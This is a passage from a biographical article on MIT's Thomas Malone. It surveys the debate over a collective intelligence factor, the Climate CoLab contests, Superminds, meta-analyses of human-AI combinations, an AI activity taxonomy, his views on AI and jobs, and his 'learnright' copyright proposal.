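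The percentage of variation that a factor explains is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tasks. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis gave 86 online groups three tasks and concluded that no collective intelligence factor had emerged, although the first factor explained 42% of the variation. Even if the three tasks had been unrelated, the first factor would have explained about 33%.

Valerie Graf-Drasch and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They compared 21 experiments and found a single factor for well-structured tasks, which have one correct answer, but not for open-ended ones. The original data fit this fairly well, since *c* was most closely tied to puzzles and typing and least to brainstorming.

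Malone's side then assembled a much larger dataset. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, *c*, which predicted performance on tasks not used to calculate it. The best predictor of *c* was how well a group's members worked together, followed by their individual skill and then by the group's composition, including its share of women. This ranking gives individual ability more weight than the 2010 paper did.

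In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Erik Kommol, Christoph Riedl and Woolley refined the idea of a single factor. They analyzed a dataset of the same size and found that a model with three narrower factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, fit better than the alternatives. The model is hierarchical, so it can still have a general factor above the three, as many theories of individual intelligence do.

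### Is it just the members' intelligence?

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta raised a more basic objection in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ. The share of women, social sensitivity and turn-taking had no significant effect. If that is right, *c* adds little to what ordinary intelligence tests of a group's members already measure.

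Rowe, Hattie and Hester, who were on neither side of the dispute, reviewed the evidence in *g versus c* (2021) but did not settle the question. They found an average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on a separate task. In the smaller set of studies that also measured IQ, members' average IQ had almost no relation to group performance. This favors Malone and Woolley, but earlier reviews of research on groups had found a correlation of 0.28 for average IQ, about the same as for *c*. Most of the studies in the 2021 review were also too small to detect such correlations reliably.

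Their most awkward finding for Malone was that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. The teams often used different tasks, so this does not show that either side made a mistake. But the evidence for *c* comes mainly from the people who proposed it, and the 2021 meta-analysis, which Malone and Woolley co-wrote, does not change that.

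Later independent tests have given more support to the critics. *High-performing teams*, published in 2024, found no significant relationship between collective intelligence and turn-taking, the eyes test or the share of women. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) studied 105 pairs of Australian students. Each pair did three tasks with correct answers, including visual puzzles like those in the 2010 study. The partners' own intelligence correlated with their collective intelligence at 0.65. Confidence and social sensitivity, which was measured with a different test, also helped, but equal turn-taking did not. Pairs of women scored lower than pairs of men once the researchers allowed for the other factors.

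These results came from pairs, which are easier to coordinate than groups of four or five. The researchers had also measured individual intelligence with the other half of the same puzzle test, which probably raised the correlation. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that members' intelligence matters only a little. Intelligence probably matters a great deal when a problem has a right answer that one person can find and explain to the others. The evidence for social sensitivity is stronger than the evidence for turn-taking or the share of women, since social sensitivity also predicted performance in a test designed by skeptics.

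### The Climate CoLab

Malone told Edge in 2012 that he was spending more of his time on the Climate CoLab than on any other project. It grew out of an idea that Mark Klein, a researcher at the center, was working on in 2006. Klein wanted to combine computer simulations with an online map of the arguments about climate change, so that thousands of people could help work out what to do. On the Climate CoLab website, people wrote proposals, often with collaborators they had met there, and entered them in annual contests. The site had almost 4,000 members by November 2012.

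No single proposal can deal with every part of climate change, so the CoLab divided the problem into separate contests. In 2016, one contest was about the links between energy and water, and another was about reducing a campus's emissions. Malone, Jeffrey Nickerson, Laubacher and colleagues described a way to recombine the results, which they called a "contest web," in *Putting the Pieces Back Together Again*. In some contests people proposed parts of a solution, and in others they could assemble those parts into larger plans. The arrangement works somewhat like a supply chain, in which a carmaker builds a car from other firms' components.

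The comparison also points to a difficulty Malone knew from coordination theory. A carmaker can specify the size of each component in advance, but two climate proposals written by strangers may rely on the same land or public money. Whoever combines them has to find and resolve such conflicts, which may take as much expertise as writing the proposals did.

According to headlines collected by the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, the CoLab announced 32 winning strategies in 2015 and awarded a $10,000 prize in 2016. It opened seven more contests in 2017, again with a $10,000 grand prize. Some early winners presented their ideas at the United Nations in New York and on Capitol Hill in Washington, and the CoLab held its own conferences from 2013 to 2018.

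The prizes and briefings show that the CoLab could attract proposals that judges liked and get them heard. They do not show that governments or companies carried the proposals out, that emissions fell as a result, or that the crowd did better than specialists would have. The center could have tested the last point by asking judges to compare the winning entries with experts' plans without knowing who had written them, and then following both for several years.

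## Superminds, research on AI and his present role, 2018–2026

In May 2018 Malone published *Superminds*, a book for general readers about how people and computers can think together. He used the word "supermind" for any group that has collective intelligence, whether its members are people, machines or both. By this definition, companies, markets and the volunteers who write Wikipedia are superminds.

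### Five ways for a group to decide

Malone sorted superminds by how they make decisions. Suppose several villages fish in the same bay and must decide who may catch how much. In a hierarchy, an official sets a quota for each boat. In a democracy, the villagers vote. In a market, they buy and sell fishing permits, and the outcome is the sum of their separate deals. In a community, they follow shared norms, and anyone who takes too much loses the respect of the others. In an ecosystem, Malone's term for a group with no common rules, the owners of the biggest boats take most of the fish. He had already written about hierarchies, democracies and markets in *The Future of Work*.

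Computers can join such groups in four roles. A tool, such as a spreadsheet, does what a person directs it to do. An assistant works more independently and may suggest the next step. A peer, such as a program that trades in a stock market, does the same kind of work as the human members. A manager, such as software that sends drivers to passengers, directs other members' work. Malone thought computers might, for some time, help most by connecting people in larger numbers and new ways rather than by being intelligent themselves.

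Malone was fairly calm about AI's dangers. He thought that AI with the general abilities of a person was unlikely within the next few decades, and noted that for some 60 years researchers had been predicting it was about 20 years away. He expected automation to destroy many jobs and create others, and wanted society to help the people who lost out.

The five types are easier to recognize in an existing group than to use in designing a new one. Most organizations mix them. A company, for example, is a hierarchy that hires in a market, and its staff also follow unwritten norms. Malone and his colleagues later turned the ideas into a design method and applied it in professional services, but experience in one setting isn't enough to establish that the method works better than others. The book's examples also don't prove that adding a computer to a group usually improves the group's decisions.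 Testing that requires experiments, and by the early 2020s there were enough of them to compare.

### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled experiments that had measured how well people and an AI system each did a task alone and how well they did it together. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and yielded 370 effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, which lets researchers combine results from tests that use different scales.

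People with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, with an effect size of 0.23. In Vaccaro and colleagues' terms, the experiments showed human augmentation but not human–AI synergy.

Synergy is a demanding standard, because an organization often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or the AI will do better. The standard is also slightly too high when the two measured averages are close and the samples are small, because the higher average is picked afterwards. Still, a hospital that knows a program reads a certain kind of scan better than its doctors should want to know whether adding a doctor makes the reading worse.

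The results also differed by type of task. The combination fell short of the better partner by 0.27 when people had to decide between fixed options, but came out 0.19 ahead when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creative tasks, so the gain was not statistically significant, although the difference between the two types of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that creative work often combines an idea, which a person may supply, with much routine filling-in, which AI can do.

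Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. The combination beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. One research team had tested both situations with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%.

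If the people's mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, the person, the AI or both would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Both teams could therefore have beaten the better partner, but only the bird-watchers were good at deciding when to trust the AI over their own judgment. This fits the explanation Vaccaro and colleagues proposed. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and people who are weak at a task are probably also weak at judging when the AI is wrong.

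Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, objected that most of these experiments had given people no chance to learn when to trust the AI over their own judgment. They reanalyzed the same 74 studies. A typical study lasted a single session, with about 30 trials and no practice, and never told participants which answers were correct. Only 10 studies gave such feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human–AI combination scored 0.31 lower than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination scored 0.30 higher, though the range of uncertainty for that gain included zero.

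The objection is good, since a doctor or analyst who uses the same program for months learns where it fails. But it rests on comparisons between studies, and none of the 74 varied feedback experimentally. Only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Berger and colleagues therefore called for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Another limit of the 2024 analysis is that its experiments ended in mid-2023 and mostly used older, non-generative AI, such as programs that classify images. In October 2026 the same three researchers released a successor that covers only generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes this meta-analysis, which AI agents carry out and keep up to date. The agents search for papers, read them, extract the numbers and calculate the averages. By October 26 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420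 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

Similarly, people with generative AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20. The shortfall could be estimated using only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested the AI alone. The gain over people alone may be overestimated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains.

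AI alone clearly outperformed people on decisions, but the two performed about equally on creative tasks. That may help explain the 2024 contrast between decisions and creative tasks, because a person has less to add when the AI performs much better. Combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task. In 2024, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helped. The newer evidence is only suggestive, since studies that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

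To check the automation, Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from a different developer recheck 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the initial screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong averages or sample sizes among the extracted numbers. However, two models can make the same mistakes, and the researchers' own checks were equally small. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which usually test models that are no longer the newest by the time the results appear.

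Other researchers at MIT have studied why a person can make a good AI's answer worse, and Zewe (2026) describes their mathematical framework in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*. For example, a radiologist who has made a wrong diagnosis may take the AI's agreement as confirmation, even though the AI has only repeated what the radiologist already believed. The remedy might be a screen that shows how uncertain the AI is and prompts the radiologist to look for other evidence.

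Malone's group has also tried to design better combinations of people and AI. Its Supermind Ideator takes users through techniques for creative problem-solving while a language model suggests ideas. In 2024 Jennifer Heyman, Malone and colleagues argued that this kind of guidance can increase creativity.

### A map of work

A manager needs to know the parts of the work before dividing it between people and AI. In March 2026 Malone's group published a classification of work activities in *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare et al., 2026). It builds on the Process Handbook, his earlier database of business activities, and starts from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 20,000 tasks in more than 900 occupations.

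Many O*NET entries combine several activities. For example, "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" is a single entry, but a robot that can stack boxes may not be able to buy them. Cai and colleagues used a language model to split the entries into verb-object pairs, such as "store supplies." Merging the duplicates left 15,989 "atomic" activities.

The model also matched each verb to the right meaning in WordNet, a database of English words that records which meanings are special cases of others. Walking and running, for example, are both ways of moving. These links produced 60 family trees, which the researchers arranged under three headings: acting on information ("Think"), acting on physical objects ("Do") and acting with other people or activities ("Interact"). Two of them then corrected the result by hand. In WordNet, for instance, typing is a kind of writing, but they moved it because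 typing is a physical action and a person can type numbers or nonsense.

The finished hierarchy has 39,603 entries. More than half are the original O*NET entries, attached at the bottom, so the number of distinct activities is well below the 40,000 in the paper's summary.

Cai and colleagues applied the Process Handbook's principle of inheritance to AI. If AI can write, it can probably write reports and emails, though perhaps not a deeply personal love letter. The hierarchy of activities can also suggest uses for machines that do not exist yet. Someone who expects a robot to learn to dress people can look up "dress" and find entries for dressing patients, children, shop mannequins and cadavers.

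To see where people use AI now, Cai and colleagues took 13,275 applications from There's an AI for That, a website that catalogues AI software. They used a language model to place each one under the most specific activity that covered its main purpose. For robots, they used industry figures on 20.8 million installations in 2024 and assigned 66 types of robot to activities by hand. They also estimated how much money each activity accounted for. The table shows the shares, which can add up to more than 100% because some activities, such as passing on information, count as both thinking and interacting.

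| Type of activity | Software applications | Robots | Estimated market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 92% | 2% | 72% |
| Do | 0% | 89% | 12% |
| Interact | 32% | 11% | 48% |

Creating information alone accounted for 36% of the market value, and just 1.6% of the activities accounted for over 60% of it. More than three quarters of the robots were floor cleaners. The number of applications grew much faster between 2022 and 2024 than the range of activities they covered.

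Part of this concentration probably comes from the method, which counts a general-purpose chatbot only once, under its main purpose, even though it can draft a contract, plan a trip and check a spreadsheet. People may therefore already use chatbots for an activity that has no application of its own. The robot figures exclude military robots and self-driving passenger cars.

The money figures are rougher still, because Cai and colleagues divided an estimated $140 billion software market among the applications by price and by how many visitors to the website had saved each one, and saves are a weak guide to sales. Seven of the researchers checked the language model's choices for 30 applications and rated about 81% of them at least as good as their own. That result is reassuring, but the test was small. The researchers have not yet tested whether the hierarchy correctly predicts where AI will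 work next.

### Jobs

The classification also does not separate AI that replaces a worker from AI that helps one, so it cannot show how many jobs will be lost. In April 2026, The Boston Globe ran a column under a headline about more than 200,000 Boston-area workers who could lose their jobs to AI within five years. MIT Sloan's summary of the column describes only Malone's method, so readers could easily credit him with the estimate.

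The estimate came from Digital Planet, a research center at Tufts University, which puts the possible losses at over 200,000 jobs in the Boston area and 260,000 in Massachusetts. These figures come from its American AI Jobs Risk Index, which, according to The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*, draws on 15 years of labor market data and on research into AI adoption. The blog post *More swell news on the AI Front* (2026) quotes the Globe column as saying that Malone's team had not estimated how many jobs AI would destroy or create. Malone told the Globe that people were "overestimating how bad it's going to be." MIT News reports that he thought health care jobs were relatively safe because they require empathy, ethics and teamwork.

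Malone said something similar to The Guardian at about the same time. In *Tech companies are cutting jobs and betting on AI* (Abril, 2026), he said that many people were "overestimating the rate at which jobs will change," and recalled that forecasters had made the same mistake about the dotcom boom and self-driving cars. He added that a struggling company has a reason to blame AI for its cuts, since that makes a better story.

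Three months later Malone signed "We Must Act Now," a statement that sounds much more urgent. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized it, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed. Fortune (2026) quotes its opening claim that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The signatories warned that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks they named included large-scale job losses, and the opportunities included higher living standards. They wanted economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building the necessary institutions at once.

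The two positions are compatible. The statement is about what AI may do within a decade, while Malone's remark to The Guardian was about how fast most people expect jobs to change. Someone can think rapid upheaval is less likely than the headlines suggest and still want governments to prepare for it, especially since new institutions take years to build. The positions are still in some tension, because if employers adopt AI as slowly as Malone expects, governments have more time than the statement's title implies. His signature also suggests that he now takes the possibility of very powerful AI within ten years more seriously than he did in *Superminds*.

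### Learnright

In 2023 Malone proposed a "learnright," a legal right that would let copyright holders license, or refuse, the use of their work to train AI. US copyright law lets authors stop others from copying their books, but not from reading and learning from them. Malone thinks this arrangement depended on the limits of human learning, because no reader could absorb millions of works and then produce competing ones within seconds.

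He developed the idea with two legal scholars. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) distinguishes it from two other approaches. Some scholars argue that training on copyrighted work without permission is already illegal because it is not "fair use," the exception that allows some unlicensed copying. Others would accept the training but charge AI companies a levy or a compulsory license fee. Unlike a compulsory license, which pays authors but does not let them refuse, a learnright would let them refuse or agree to be paid. They would also not have to wait for the courts to decide what fair use covers. In *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.’*, Malone and Pasquale (2026) counted 87 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States by March 2026.

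In that essay, published in July, they proposed adding the learnright to copyright law as a seventh exclusive right. Creators would opt in by registering their work. They could then negotiate through brokers or a clearinghouse like ASCAP, which collects royalties from radio stations and passes them on to songwriters and publishers. Supply and demand would set the prices. To enforce the law, auditors would inspect the companies' lists of training data, employees who reported violations would receive rewards, and penalties would exceed the price of a license.

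Malone and his co-authors argue mainly that if AI can cheaply imitate or paraphrase new work, fewer people will pay for the original, fewer creators will make a living, and AI companies will eventually run short of new material. They also appeal to fairness. Eastwood, in *How ‘learnrights’ would compensate creators for AI model training*, reports that they found it troubling for American AI companies to accuse China's DeepSeek of stealing from them while using other people's work without payment.

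Some legal scholars object that collective licensing on this scale would be too cumbersome. Malone and Pasquale answered that workable payment schemes had emerged for many earlier technologies. Such a scheme works for music on the radio, but a station can list the songs it plays, while an AI company trains on millions of texts and cannot easily tell how much each one contributed. The proposal avoids part of this problem by auditing only what goes into a model, but brokers would still have to decide how to share the money.

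The amounts may also be too small to preserve the incentives. If AI companies paid $1 billion a year for ten million registered works, an equal split would give each work $100. A large publisher with thousands of titles would notice the income, but a novelist with three books would be unlikely to write a fourth because of it. The right to refuse may be worth more to such a writer than the fee, unless the AI company could use similar books by other people just as well.

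Another objection is that free access to more material makes AI systems better and more diverse, which benefits their users. Pasquale and his co-authors replied that this benefit would not last, because free use would discourage people from creating the material. Whether they are right depends on how far creators' incomes fall and how many creators stop working as a result, and nobody yet knows either. A national law would also leave companies free to train their models in countries without one. The learnright is a coherent answer to a real gap in the law, but its supporters still have to show that it would pay a meaningful amount to enough creators.

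### Present posts

Malone remains the Patrick J. McGovern Professor of Management at MIT Sloan, where he is also a professor of information technology and of work and organizational studies. He teaches organizational design, information technology and leadership. His MIT Sloan faculty page lists two executive courses on AI, with sessions scheduled throughout 2027.

Malone very probably still directs the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence. Eastwood calls him simply the center's director in an article that was online by May 2026. His MIT Sloan biography lists "founding director" among his current posts and puts his directorship of the older Center for Coordination Science under "previously," though some universities also use "founding director" for people who have stepped down.

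Malone has consulted for organizations outside MIT and served on their boards, but MIT Sloan does not name them or say which of these roles continue. He holds an honorary doctorate from the University of Zurich. His more recent honors include an award from the U.S. Presidential Scholars Foundation and an honorary fellowship of the Argentinian Engineers Center.
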